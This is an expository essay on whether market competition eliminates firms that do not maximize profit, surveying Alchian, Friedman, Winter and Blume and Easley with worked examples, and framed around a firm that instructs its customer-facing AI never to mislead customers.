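# When market competition eliminates firms that do not maximize profit

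## The question, and how to measure selection among firms

Market selection is the process by which competition changes which firms exist and their market shares. Firms that earn more can expand, and firms that earn less may shrink or close, so the mix of business practices in an industry can shift even if no manager changes their mind. The market selection hypothesis is the stronger claim that this process leaves only profit-maximizing firms or, in the version for financial markets, only investors with correct beliefs. Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953) argued that competition favors firms that make money, whatever their managers intend, and economists have used the argument ever since to justify treating firms as profit maximizers.

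Suppose two firms sell broadband contracts in the same city and use the same AI to talk to customers. One tells the AI never to mislead a customer. The other gives no such instruction, and some people sign up with it because they wrongly conclude from the conversation that the price is fixed for two years. The first firm forgoes those sales. I call it an ethically constrained user of AI, meaning a business that tells its AI to refuse some profitable actions on ethical grounds. Does competition eventually remove this firm or push it to delete the instruction, and how long would either take? The same question arises for firms with human sales staff, and nearly all the relevant theory and evidence concerns such firms.

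### Profit, retained earnings and survival

Profit maximization means choosing the actions with the highest expected present value of payments to the owners, as in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999). "Present value" counts later money for less than money now, and "expected" averages over the risks. Under this definition, honest dealing is often the profit-maximizing choice. Suppose a misleading sale brings in $100 today but has a 50% chance of losing later business with a present value of $300. The expected loss is $150, so a profit-maximizing firm refuses the sale. An instruction never to mislead therefore conflicts with profit maximization only when it rules out a deception that would be profitable even after refunds, fines and lost reputation.

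Retained earnings are profit that a firm keeps and reinvests instead of paying out to its owners. The firm can use them to buy equipment and stock, and Dutta and Radner point out that they also insure it against a later shortage of cash. Retained earnings limit the growth of a firm that cannot raise money from outside.

In this literature, a firm survives if its market share does not shrink to zero in the long run. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) uses a similar test, in which competition drives a firm out if its share of all retained earnings in the economy tends to zero. This is much stricter than the everyday meaning of survival. A firm can stay in business for a century, grow every year and still fail the test because its rivals grew faster. So even if a theorem shows that non-maximizers do not survive, they may stay in business for more than a century.

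### Four ways a policy can disappear

Early writers were vague about how competition eliminates a firm that does not maximize profit. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, find two mechanisms in the later literature. Either the firm uses up its retained earnings, or it cannot raise new capital or even keep the capital it has. To judge whether a policy survives, such as an instruction never to mislead, it helps to distinguish four mechanisms.

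The firm may run out of money. In Dutta and Radner's model, capital at the end of a period equals capital at the start, plus earnings, minus whatever the owners withdraw. The firm fails the first time its capital reaches zero. A costly policy lowers earnings, so the firm fails sooner.

A firm can also stay solvent but lose share to rivals that grow faster. If the honest broadband firm opens one new branch for every two its competitor opens, the competitor will eventually serve most customers in the country.

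Capital markets can also select against firms that do not maximize profit. Investors may decline to fund a firm that covers its costs but returns less than they could get elsewhere, or someone may buy the firm and change how it runs. Dutta and Radner note that a takeover can end an entrepreneur's control of a firm that is not in financial distress. They also note that the threat is limited, because the buyer has to pay for a large block of shares, may have to fight for shareholders' votes, and risks losing the knowledge of the people who run the firm. If the policy costs a firm $500,000 a year, ending it permanently is worth $5 million at a discount rate of 10%, so a takeover that costs $8 million would lose money.

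Acquisition is the most common end for large companies. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the disappearances, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. These figures show how companies disappear from the stock market record, but not why. Firms merge for many reasons, and a buyer may keep the acquired firm's policies or may even have wanted the firm for its good reputation.

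Finally, the firm may stay in business but drop the policy. Its managers see a competitor's sales, decide that acting on principle loses them too much money, and delete one line from the AI's instructions.

Insolvency removes the people who chose the policy, takeover replaces them, and loss of market share moves business to firms that other people run. When a firm drops its policy, the same people stay in charge but act differently. Alchian made a similar distinction between the environment "adopting" some firms over others and firms adapting by imitation and by trial and error. Only the first process is market selection in the strict sense, although competitive pressure can cause both.

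Price's equation, an identity from evolutionary biology, separates selection from change within firms. *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* (Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, 2014) applies it to firms. The change in a characteristic's industry average equals the covariance between the characteristic and firms' relative growth, plus the average change within firms, weighted by their market shares at the end of the period. *Population Thinking, Price's Equation and the Analysis of Economic Evolution* calls these parts the selection effect and the innovation effect. Suppose firms with the honesty policy start the year with 50% of the market and, because they grow more slowly, end it with 49.5%. During the year, firms with a tenth of that share abandon the policy, so it covers only 44.55% of the market. Selection accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the fall, and changes of policy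 account for the other 4.95. Someone who saw only the total fall of 5.45 points would wrongly conclude that honest firms were losing customers quickly.

### The arithmetic of market share

How fast a group of firms loses share depends on the difference between its growth rate and everyone else's. Suppose one group grows at a rate g1 a year and another at g2. After t years the first is e^(g1 × t) times its original size and the second e^(g2 × t) times. Divide one by the other and take logarithms:

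ln(ratio of sizes after t years) = ln(ratio of sizes at the start) + (g1 − g2) × t

So the logarithm of the ratio changes by g1 minus g2 each year. Growth common to both groups cancels, so a boom that raises every firm's growth rate by three points has no effect on shares. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, derive the same law for any set of types that multiply independently at constant rates, and show that the share of the fastest-growing type approaches 100 percent.

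Suppose the unconstrained firms grow at 8% a year and the constrained firms at 6%, and each group starts with half the market. For the constrained group to fall to a tenth of the market, the unconstrained group has to become nine times its size. That takes ln(9)/0.02 years, or about 110. (The formula treats growth as continuous. If 8% and 6% are ordinary annual rates, the answer is about 118.) Over those 110 years the constrained firms grow to roughly 730 times their original size, and they lose market share only because the others grow to about 6,600 times theirs.

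The decline is also uneven. Baez and Pollard (2015), in *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems*, derive what biologists call the replicator equation, which applies to genes and, in one of their illustrations, to chains of restaurants: a type's share rises or falls at a proportional rate equal to its own growth minus the average growth of the whole population. With two groups this works out as

yearly change in the share s = s × (1 − s) × (difference in growth rates)

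If the slower group holds half the market and grows two percentage points a year slower than the rest, it loses half a percentage point of market share a year. Once its share is down to a tenth, it loses less than a fifth of a point a year. Its share takes another 120 years to fall from a tenth to a hundredth, and it never reaches exactly zero.

The calculation spans about a century, but few firms last that long. Daepp and colleagues estimate that the half-life of a publicly traded company is about a decade, regardless of sector or age. At that rate, about one in 2,000 of the original companies would remain after 110 years. The two groups in the example can therefore persist only if new firms adopt each policy, or if buyers continue it in the firms they acquire. The replicator equation leaves this out. In that equation, as Baez and Pollard observe, a type that starts at zero stays at zero,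 so it cannot represent a founder who adopts a policy nobody else has. If some founders in every generation choose restraint, the constrained share can settle above zero even though each constrained firm grows more slowly than its rivals.

The formula also requires constant growth rates. Bratus and colleagues analyze a case in which each type's growth rate is proportional to its own current share, roughly as in a market where size itself attracts customers. The type with the largest product of growth coefficient and initial share then wins. With two types whose coefficients are 8 and 6, the type with the lower coefficient still takes the whole market if it starts with more than four sevenths of it.

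### Slow erosion and the loss threshold

To get from an ethical policy to a growth rate takes two steps. The cost of restraint is the return on capital, in percentage points a year, that a firm gives up by keeping to its ethical limits. If the broadband firm would earn 10% on its capital without the instruction and earns 8% with it, the cost of restraint is two points. The growth gap is the difference in yearly growth rate between unconstrained and constrained firms, and pass-through is the fraction of a difference in profit that turns into a difference in growth:

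growth gap = pass-through × cost of restraint

The two-point gap in the example could come from a cost of two points with full pass-through, or from a cost of four points with a pass-through of one half. If a policy costs two points and the pass-through is one quarter, the gap is half a point, and the fall from half the market to a tenth takes about 440 years.

There are good reasons to expect pass-through below one. The owners of a profitable firm may prefer to take the money out, or may not want a bigger firm. Holm and colleagues add that a growing firm may have to offer higher wages to attract staff, which raises its costs. In *Theories of market selection*, Fontanelli (2023) surveys models in which a single parameter sets how strongly a firm's advantage over the market average changes its market share. He interprets a low value as a sign that customers face search and switching costs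 or do not know what is on offer. The parameter plays much the same role as pass-through, although in many of the models the advantage is in productivity, not profit.

So far the constrained firm has been profitable, only less so than its rivals, and firms like it lose market share slowly. If the cost of restraint exceeds the firm's whole margin, it loses money and can fail much sooner. Suppose that unconstrained firms earn 5% on capital and that a constrained firm has $100 million in capital, including $10 million in cash reserves. If restraint costs three points, the firm earns 2%, and even with full pass-through, firms like it would take about 73 years to fall from half the market to a tenth. If restraint costs seven points, the firm loses $2 million a year and uses up its reserves in five years. It must then raise outside money, change its policy or liquidate.

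The second calculation depends on the size of the margin and not on pass-through, because a firm that loses money every year fails when its reserves run out, however weakly profit affects growth in its industry. Margins vary a great deal between markets. Where rivals earn only 1% on capital, a cost of two percentage points is enough to make a firm fail.

The two cases are hard to separate in practice because earnings fluctuate. In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm with positive average earnings can still go bankrupt after a run of bad years. Even a cost of restraint well below its profit margin makes bankruptcy more likely, since the firm rebuilds its reserves more slowly after each loss. Erosion of market share can also end in bankruptcy. Many of the models in Fontanelli's survey include a minimum market share below which a firm goes bankrupt, because they assume that a firm too small for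 its market cannot cover its fixed costs. A constrained firm with heavy fixed costs may lose share slowly for decades and then close suddenly.

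## The case that competition leaves only profit maximizers

The survival argument came out of a dispute over how managers set prices. In economic theory, firms produce up to the point where marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals marginal revenue, the extra income from selling it. Stopping earlier forgoes profitable sales, and going further means making units that cost more than they bring in. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch published interviews with British businessmen who described a simpler method of working out the full cost of a product and setting the price from it by rule of thumb. According to Heflebower's *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices* (1955), many economists hailed this as an original theory of pricing, although versions of it had been around for a long time.

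The argument grew fiercest in the *American Economic Review* between March 1946 and March 1947. Richard Lester attacked the theory's account of wages and employment, and they disputed evidence that employers hardly change the number of people they employ when wages change. Fritz Machlup defended the theory, partly with an analogy he returned to in *Theories of the Firm* (1967). A driver overtaking a truck sizes up the situation and goes, but an economist can model the decision with speeds and distances that the driver never calculates. The model predicts that traffic will slow down in fog, but not what any one driver will do.

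Lester held that businesspeople do not think in terms of marginal cost, and Machlup held that they do. Armen Alchian told a conference decades later that both positions were irrelevant. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008) quotes the remark and traces the idea to a class in which Alchian was explaining the two men's articles. Stephen Enke, a colleague, heard about it and urged him to write it up.

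### Alchian: survival without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, went further than the critics, arguing that under uncertainty "maximize profit" is not even a usable guide for a manager. Suppose a shop can open a branch that will earn either $300,000 or nothing, with equal chances, or refit its present premises and earn between $100,000 and $140,000. Either plan could turn out to be more profitable. Their ranges of possible outcomes overlap, and Alchian called it nonsensical to ask which range is the maximum. Dutta and Radner's definition of profit maximization avoids this problem by ranking plans by their expected value, which favors the branch. Alchian had objected that the average ignores how widely the outcomes are spread.

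Alchian's work at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that served the US Air Force, had shown him how large the uncertainty could be. Levallois recounts that Alchian studied the production of 22 types of wartime aircraft and tested the formulas contractors used to predict labor costs. For a run of 1,000 planes, the predictions were wrong by 25 percent on average. A manager with such poor forecasts cannot choose rationally between two methods whose predicted costs differ by 5 percent.

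Alchian proposed to start from whether firms succeed or fail. Firms that realize positive profits survive and those that suffer losses disappear, whatever their managers intended or understood. He illustrated this with thousands of travelers who set out from Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving after a while, even though the travelers didn't know. If the gasoline moves to another road, some of the stranded travelers can start again, so the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveler has changed course.

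The same reasoning accounted for Lester's evidence. Suppose every employer truthfully says that higher wages do not affect how many people the firm employs. Some factories in the industry use 10 hours of labor and $50 of machinery per unit, and others use 5 hours and $110. At a wage of $10 an hour, the labor-intensive factories produce more cheaply, at $150 a unit against $160. At $15 an hour, their cost rises to $200, against $185 for the mechanized factories. The mechanized factories now have the better chance of surviving and growing, so the industry ends up using less labor per unit, as the theory predicts, although no manager responded to the wage. A questionnaire about each firm's own decisions could not detect this change, because it happens in the mix of firms.

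Chance plays a large part in this account, and Alchian warned against inferring skill from a firm's long survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is back to even. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if they leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so will be playing after a thousand years. So a firm that has kept to strict ethical limits for a century is weak evidence that the limits are profitable. To judge that, one would also have to know how many similar firms started out.

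### Better than actual rivals

In Alchian's account, firms earn positive profits by doing better than their actual competitors, even if they fall short of an ideal firm. He compared this to a race, which somebody wins even when none of the runners is trying hard. If every firm in a town wastes a tenth of its revenue, firms there can survive despite the waste.

Alchian then restored purposeful behavior to the model. Managers who cannot calculate the best policy copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. This explains the customary markups that Hall and Hitch had found, which began as imitations of past success and became rules. Some imitators copy badly and find something better by accident, while others innovate on purpose. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

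Firms also learn by trial and error, but Alchian doubted that this leads them to the best policy. A firm that accepts only changes that raise profit immediately can get stuck, like a nearsighted grasshopper on top of one rock that may have to climb down before it can reach the top of the whole mound. When conditions keep changing, a manager also cannot tell whether profit rose because of the new policy or because of something else.

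Survival does not imply that a firm maximizes profit. How common a practice becomes depends on how likely people are to try it and how likely it is to survive once tried, and Alchian saw no reason to expect people to try the best practices. Economists have nevertheless attached his name to the claim that natural selection produces profit-maximizing firms. Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, points out that Alchian carefully rejected that claim. Levallois disagrees in part, and reads Alchian as trusting that an industry will tend toward maximizing firms if it has enough time and competition. Alchian did write that selection may push the surviving firms toward an optimum that none of them can know. But he also wrote that equating positive with maximum profit under perfect competition conceals an important difference behind "a very implausible assumption." Kay's reading is therefore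 stronger on the strict claim that only maximizers remain.

### How Enke and Friedman reached maximization

Enke argued in 1951, in a passage that Blume and Easley quote, that if firms compete actively, only those that have "almost or completely" optimized their position, by luck or by skill, survive in the long run. Firms that come close to the optimum earn normal profit, the return their owners could get on their capital elsewhere at similar risk. Firms that earn less cannot stay in business, so an economist can make predictions as if every firm knew how to maximize its long-run profit.

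Active competition has this effect because it lowers the price. Suppose three firms can make a product for $8, $9 and $10 a unit, with normal profit counted as a cost. At a price of $11, all three earn more than normal profit. The $8 firm expands and newcomers copy its methods, which brings the price down. At $9.50 the $10 firm is no longer viable, and at $8 only firms with the best methods are left, earning only normal profit. Survival still depends on how a firm compares with its rivals, but the rivals are now so good that a firm must come close to maximizing profit to survive. If a $7 method is possible but nobody has discovered it, the price stops falling at $8. Enke also limited the claim to active competitors, which excludes isolated monopolies, whose owners can waste money indefinitely.

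Milton Friedman, who had refereed Alchian's article for the *Journal of Political Economy*, instead used selection to defend the assumption of profit maximization in economic theory. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he argued that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts, and that the realism of its assumptions is largely irrelevant. He thought asking businessmen why they act as they do was about as useful as asking octogenarians why they have lived so long.

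Selection explains why the assumption that firms maximize profit might predict well even though it is unrealistic. A firm may decide by habit or by chance. If its behavior happens to match an informed maximizer's choice, it prospers and acquires resources to expand. If not, it loses resources and survives only if outsiders keep supplying more. Friedman concluded that natural selection "helps to validate" the hypothesis that firms maximize returns. He also compared firms to expert billiard players, who shoot as if they had solved the equations of motion. *A Tale of Two Classics* distinguishes the two cases because the player's skill comes from countless hours of practice, whereas the firm only has to have survived selection.

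Friedman needed an assumption to work only for the problem at hand. He expected that treating cigarette makers as perfect competitors would correctly predict how a tax affects retail prices. That assumption would have failed during the Second World War. Costs rose under price control, so perfect competitors would have cut production, but the cigarette companies increased it substantially, partly because each wanted to protect its market share and brand. A theory can therefore predict an industry's response to a tax without showing that each firm in it maximizes profit, let alone that a particular firm that gives up some profit will disappear. Machlup's theory of traffic has the same limit. Predicting that such firms will disappear requires a model of how capital moves between firms.

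### The retained-earnings model

Sidney Winter began to build such models in the 1960s, and Richard Nelson and Winter developed them in a 1982 book. As Blume and Easley describe their basic case, prices are fixed, all firms have access to the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting what they earn. In a bare version, each firm follows one decision rule forever, and its capital changes according to

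capital next year = capital this year × (1 + reinvested fraction × return on capital)

The argument needs both simplifying assumptions, fixed prices and a technology open to all. With fixed prices, a rule that earns 10 percent today will still earn 10 percent in a hundred years, whatever other firms do, so the ranking of the rules never changes. Because all firms can use the same technology, differences in return come only from their decision rules. If all firms reinvest the same fraction of their profit, those using the most profitable rule grow fastest, and their share of all capital approaches 100 percent.

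Competition can lead indirectly to a market with only profit maximizers. Suppose three rules earn returns of 10%, 8% and 5%, and every firm reinvests all its profits. Few firms have discovered the best rule, so those using it start with only 1% of the capital.

| Years elapsed | Share of rule earning 10% | Share of rule earning 8% | Share of rule earning 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 49% | 50% |
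| 50 | 4% | 77% | 19% |
| 100 | 11% | 84% | 5% |
| 200 | 44% | 55% | less than 1% |
| 300 | 83% | 17% | close to 0% |

The 8% rule gains share for more than 90 years before it starts to lose. It could belong to well-run firms whose ethical limits cost them two percentage points. As long as badly run firms hold much of the market, these firms outperform most of their rivals and take share from them. They start to lose share only once equally well-run firms without such limits have become numerous. Someone who watched this industry for its first half-century would conclude that competition favors firms with ethical limits.

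No firm in this model makes a loss, because prices are fixed. In Enke's account, the price falls until less efficient firms can no longer cover their costs, which can happen within a few years. The proof that the best rule wins depends on fixed prices, so it cannot be combined with Enke's falling prices to show that the rule wins quickly.

Blume and Easley prove a more general result, in which owners decide for themselves how much to reinvest. Each owner has one firm and cannot borrow or sell shares. Write R for the gross return, meaning next year's revenue per dollar invested now, and β for the owner's discount factor, the weight that the owner puts on consumption a year later. For two owners, k and h, calculate every year

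(βk × Rk) / (βh × Rh)

and multiply the results together, year after year. If the running product tends to zero, owner k's share of all retained earnings also tends to zero. With equally patient owners and returns of 8% and 10%, the yearly factor is 1.08/1.10, or about 0.98. The product is down to 0.16 after a century and keeps falling. Prices may vary in this theorem, provided that the maximizing firm's return stays consistently ahead. (R is strictly the return on the last dollar invested. To use average returns, as here, one has to assume that the non-maximizing firm does not enjoy increasing returns to investment.)

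The proof depends on what the owners want. Owner k earns less on each dollar left in the firm, so k has less reason to leave it there. Over time k takes the money out and spends it, and the firm dwindles. This is k's best choice given how the firm is run, so the process in the theorem need not involve bankruptcy.

Patience matters as much as profit in this result. If k's discount factor is 0.97 and h's is 0.95, then k's firm earning 8% outgrows h's firm earning 10%, because 0.97 × 1.08 is slightly more than 0.95 × 1.10. Under the theorem, selection therefore favors profit maximizers only if their owners are at least about as patient as the owners of other firms. In a 1964 critique of Friedman, Winter tried to identify when selection would favor maximizers. Hodgson (1994) reexamines that critique in *Optimisation and Evolution*. Nelson and Winter warned that the ranking of rules can change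 when prices do.

### Investors and takeovers

Few large firms fund themselves from retained earnings alone, and selection may be much faster if investors can choose where to put their money. Blume and Easley consider an economy with complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event, and investors whose expectations are correct. Nobody in this economy funds a firm that does not maximize profit, so such a firm never produces anything. The selection hypothesis is true from the start, though in a sense that Blume and Easley call trivial, since no selection takes place. If some investors are mistaken about which firms are profitable, non-maximizing firms can raise money, and whether they survive depends on whether those investors keep their wealth.

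Investors who understand a firm perfectly can still own it after it adopts a costly policy, because the share price falls to reflect the lower profits. Suppose investors require a 6% return and a company with $100 million in capital would earn exactly that, but an ethical limit lowers its return to 4%. If the company pays out its $4 million a year indefinitely, its shares are worth about $67 million in total, and anyone who buys at that price earns 6%. The loss falls on whoever owned the shares when investors learned of the policy. But the company will find it hard to raise money for expansion, because each new dollar it invests earns four cents a year and adds only about 67 cents to its value.

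The low share price also makes the company a takeover target. A buyer who pays $67 million for it and drops the policy owns a company worth $100 million. In theory, the threat of a takeover disciplines managers even where customers and lenders do not. A listed company could therefore lose its ethical limits within months, long before slower growth visibly reduced its market share.

The free-rider problem weakens the threat, as Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed in 1980. Suppose the company's shares trade at $67 and a buyer offers $80. A small shareholder reasons that her decision will not determine whether the bid succeeds. If it succeeds without her, the new owner drops the policy and her share is worth $100, so she does better to keep it. If the other small shareholders reason the same way, the bid fails. To succeed, the buyer would have to offer $100, but then the existing shareholders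 would get the whole gain and the buyer would still have to pay the cost of the bid.

Buyers can partly get around this problem. A buyer who quietly acquires 5% of the shares at $67 before announcing a bid makes about $1.7 million on them if the price rises to $100, which may cover the fees of the lawyers and bankers. Rules that let a successful bidder force out the remaining shareholders at the bid price also help, because shareholders then gain nothing by holding out. But takeovers still discipline firms only loosely, because a small loss of value does not justify a bid, and nobody can take over a privately owned firm whose owner refuses to sell.

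### Ethical limits under free entry

The argument that competition eliminates firms with ethical limits is strongest where anyone can enter the market and copy the best methods. In Blume and Easley's model of competitive equilibrium, every firm earns zero profit, meaning its revenue just covers its costs, including the cost of capital. Such a firm has no surplus to spend on its principles. Machlup noted that even the leading advocates of models in which managers pursue goals besides profit preferred to assume profit maximization in markets with effective competition, because managers there have little discretion. Gary Becker applied similar reasoning to employers who give up profit to discriminate.

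Suppose free entry has pushed the return in the broadband business down to 6%, the normal rate, and a company that refuses to mislead its customers earns 4%. Whether it can survive depends on who supplied its capital. If the company has $100 million, of which it borrowed $80 million at 6%, it earns $4 million a year and owes $4.8 million in interest. If it meets the shortfall out of capital, the owners' $20 million runs out in the eighteenth year. If the owners put up all the money themselves, the company can carry on indefinitely at 4%, and the owners give up the $2 million a year that they could have earned elsewhere. Owners can therefore still pay for ethical conduct themselves when competition leaves the firm no profit above the normal rate to spend on it.

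Another advantage might cover the honest company's cost. If it has found a cheaper way to run its network, worth two points of return, it can match its rivals' 6%. Where technology is open to all, rivals soon copy the method, the price falls again, and the honest company's return drops back below normal. If they cannot copy it, for instance because the saving comes from a favorable location, the company can survive as long as it holds the location. Its owners still pay for the policy, since they could earn more by renting the site to a less scrupulous competitor.

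Competition selects firms by what they do, whatever their motives. When honesty is the most profitable policy, a company whose owners are honest on principle does as well as one whose owners have calculated that honesty pays. The principled company falls behind only once deception becomes more profitable.

The cost also doesn't matter if every firm bears it. Suppose all the broadband companies in a country refuse to mislead customers. The price settles at a level where honest companies earn 6%, and their customers pay for the policy. This is like Alchian's race in which all the competitors loaf, and it can last as long as no company breaks with the policy. With free entry, a single newcomer that is willing to mislead customers can start to undo it. The newcomer earns 8% at the existing price, so it expands and others copy it. The price falls until the companies that mislead customers earn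 6% and the honest ones earn 4%.

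## The case that selection works only under special conditions

In biology, natural selection works on traits that parents pass on to their offspring, but firms have no genes. In 1952 the economist Edith Penrose attacked the idea that firms evolve in a similar way. Her article criticized Alchian and also Kenneth Boulding, who had compared firms to living organisms. Levallois writes in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* that Penrose accepted that an analogy can explain something if the two processes have enough in common. She thought these two did not, because people run firms with a purpose, usually to make money.

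Alchian assumed that an economist who knows the conditions for survival can predict which kinds of firm will remain. Penrose replied that firms change those conditions. A bakery that worries about the price of flour may sign a long contract with a mill, or buy the mill, and its rivals then have to respond. To predict the survivors, an economist would have to foresee this whole chain of responses, and Penrose thought economists knew far too little to do so. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, reads her article as also arguing that competition takes time to eliminate a firm, so it can eliminate a business practice only if the firm keeps it long enough.

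Penrose also objected to the politics of the analogy, which she thought gave the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness.'" She quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had compared big business to a rose grown by sacrificing the early buds around it. That objection concerns how people use the argument and doesn't settle whether it is true. Her complaint about motives also has limited force against Alchian, because he had allowed for deliberate imitation and innovation. Her point about continuity is harder to answer, and Sidney Winter built on it.

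### Lasting rules and new errors

*Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter, 1964) distinguishes a firm's actions from the rules that lead to them, such as rules for pricing or investment. A firm's profit in a given year depends on its actions that year, but only its rules carry over to the next. Selection can therefore favor profitable behavior only if rules last, differ between firms and stay with a firm as it grows.

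Suppose an industry has two production methods, which return 10% and 2%, and every manager tosses a coin each January to choose between them. Half the capital goes into the better method, and by December the firms using it own 51.9% of the total. When the managers toss again, the better method's share returns to half. In Price's equation, selection adds 1.9 percentage points to that share each year, and changes within firms remove them. After a century, half the capital would still be in the worse method. Alchian's travelers from Chicago avoid this problem only because each of them picks one road and stays on it; if they chose a new road every morning, nearly all of them would soon run out of gasoline.

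Some practices work less well as a firm grows. A baker who tastes every batch may earn 15% from one shop but only 5% from twenty, because he can't taste every batch in all of them. Competition also acts on whole firms rather than on each practice separately. In a later paper, which Tokumaru quotes, Winter argued that a firm with one excellent practice can survive blunders elsewhere, and that those blunders may spread along with its success. For example, a retailer with the best warehouses could spread a wasteful hiring policy.

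Even where rules do last, competition may fail to separate maximizers from other firms. Winter analyzed a "selection equilibrium," in which every remaining firm earns zero profit and none grows or shrinks. For example, one bakery might recalculate its best output whenever prices change, while another always runs its ovens for eight hours a day. If eight hours happens to be the most profitable choice at today's price, the bakeries earn the same and both survive. If the price of bread then rises enough to justify ten hours, only the first bakery adjusts. Competition can now remove the second, but only if the higher price lasts long enough, which is far from certain.

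In a 1971 article, and in Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), firms that lose money also search for new rules. Firms that are doing well have no such reason to search, so a better rule can go undiscovered when all firms are doing well. The 1971 article's title refers to an "innovating remnant", a group of firms that keep experimenting even when they are doing well.

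New firms can also reintroduce old mistakes. Suppose one rule makes firms grow two percentage points a year faster than another, and that each year new firms replace 5% of the industry's capital, with half of the new capital following the worse rule. If s is the share of capital following the better rule, selection raises s by 0.02 × s × (1 − s) a year and entry changes it by −0.05 × (s − 0.5). The two effects cancel when s is about 60%, so about 40% of the capital follows the worse rule permanently. If the growth gap were 20 points, about 11% of the capital would still follow the worse rule.

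Finally, competition removes a mistaken firm only if a better one is present. Leoni (2008), in *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit*, models a monopolist that must buy contracts for next period's inputs before it knows its costs or its customers' demand. If it misjudges the probabilities, it earns less, but its long-run profit stays positive unless its errors grow without limit. Once rivals enter and at least one predicts accurately, the monopolist's profit falls to zero if it keeps making mistakes.

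### Rankings that change with the price

In 1957 the economist Tjalling Koopmans objected to how his colleagues used selection. If economists believe in profit maximization because competition penalizes anything else, he wrote, "we should postulate that basis itself" and not the maximization that follows from it in certain circumstances. This means they should model the penalty. Such a model would show how long elimination takes and when it fails to happen, which economists cannot learn by simply assuming that all firms maximize profit.

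One reason to follow this advice is Nelson and Winter's warning that the ranking of rules by profit can change with market conditions. For example, one T-shirt maker might have a workshop that needs $5 of capital and $9 of running costs for each shirt it makes in a year, while another has an automated plant that needs $20 of capital but only $7 of running costs. Each firm's return on capital is the price of a shirt minus its running costs, divided by the capital per shirt.

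| Price of a shirt | Workshop's return | Automated plant's return |
|---|---|---|
| $11.00 | 40% | 20% |
| $10.00 | 20% | 15% |
| $9.50 | 10% | 12.5% |
| $9.00 | 0% | 10% |

Suppose the owners of both firms take out 10% a year and reinvest anything above that. At $11 the workshop's capital grows by 30% a year and the plant's by 10%. Each new dollar invested in the workshop also produces four times as many shirts as one invested in the plant, so the workshop's growth causes most of the fall in price that follows. Below about $9.67 the plant is more profitable. At $9.50 the workshop stops growing, while the plant keeps expanding until the price reaches $9. The workshop then earns nothing and its owners run down its capital, so the plant survives even though the workshop was more profitable at $11.

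In this case, the cheaper producer eventually survives selection because there is only one product and its price keeps falling. With two products, the ranking of producers can reverse repeatedly.

### Blume and Easley's economy without a capital market

In their 2002 paper, Blume and Easley built the kind of model that Koopmans had asked for. Workers supply a fixed amount of inputs each period and spend their income at once. As in their theorem about retained earnings, each owner has a single firm and can finance it only from that firm's revenue. A firm buys inputs in one period and sells its output in the next. It follows a fixed rule that sets its production based on current prices, next period's prices and its budget. One such rule is to earn the most revenue that the budget allows, which is profit maximization for a firm that cannot borrow. Prices clear all markets every period, and everyone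 foresees them correctly.

Blume and Easley's result about the running product of returns supports Friedman for steady states, in which each firm's share of spending on inputs stays constant. It implies that only profit maximizers persist in a steady state, provided that all owners are equally patient and at least one firm maximizes profit with each technology. A firm that earned less than a maximizer using the same technology would lose share, so the economy would not be in a steady state. If every technology is also in use, the steady state is a competitive equilibrium and Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off.

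The difficulty is that the economy may never reach a steady state. In Blume and Easley's first example, firm 1 turns a unit of input into 1 unit of good x and 0.1 units of good y, while firm 2 makes 0.001 units of x and 1 unit of y. Consumers value the combination (x^ρ + y^ρ)^(1/ρ). The lower ρ is, the more they need the two goods together, as with printers and ink. If R is firm 1's share of all retained earnings, its share in the next period is

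R × (x^(ρ−1) + 0.1 × y^(ρ−1)) / (x^ρ + y^ρ)

where x and y are total outputs. For ρ above −1.49, the shares settle at the competitive equilibrium. Below −1.49 they don't. The table follows the formula for ρ = −3, starting from equal shares. In the competitive equilibrium firm 1 would have 53% of the capital, and x would cost 0.90 times as much as y, in every period.

| Period | Firm 1's share of capital | Price of x relative to y |
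|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.46 |
| 2 | 61% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 39% | 8.2 |
| 4 | 84% | 0.007 |
| 5 | 36% | 13 |

Whenever firm 1 has too much capital, it produces so much x that the price collapses and the firm takes a large loss. Good y is now scarce, so firm 2 earns a large profit and overproduces in turn. Both firms maximize profit throughout, but the economy never reaches the competitive equilibrium. As ρ falls from −1.49, the shares first alternate between two values, then among four, and eventually move chaotically.

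In a second example, inefficient firms drive out efficient ones. Firm 1 is the same as before, and firm 2 now makes 0.05 units of x and 1 of y. Firm 3 makes 0.9 units of x and 0.15 of y, and firm 4 makes 0.3 of x and 0.7 of y. Firms 3 and 4 waste inputs. For instance, if 26% of an input goes to firm 1 and 74% to firm 2, those two firms together make as much x as firm 4 and about 0.76 units of y, compared with firm 4's 0.7. In the competitive equilibrium, only firms 1 and 2 operate. But once ρ falls below about −1.78, firm 4 keeps a share of the capital, and below about −7.6, only firms 3 and 4 remain.

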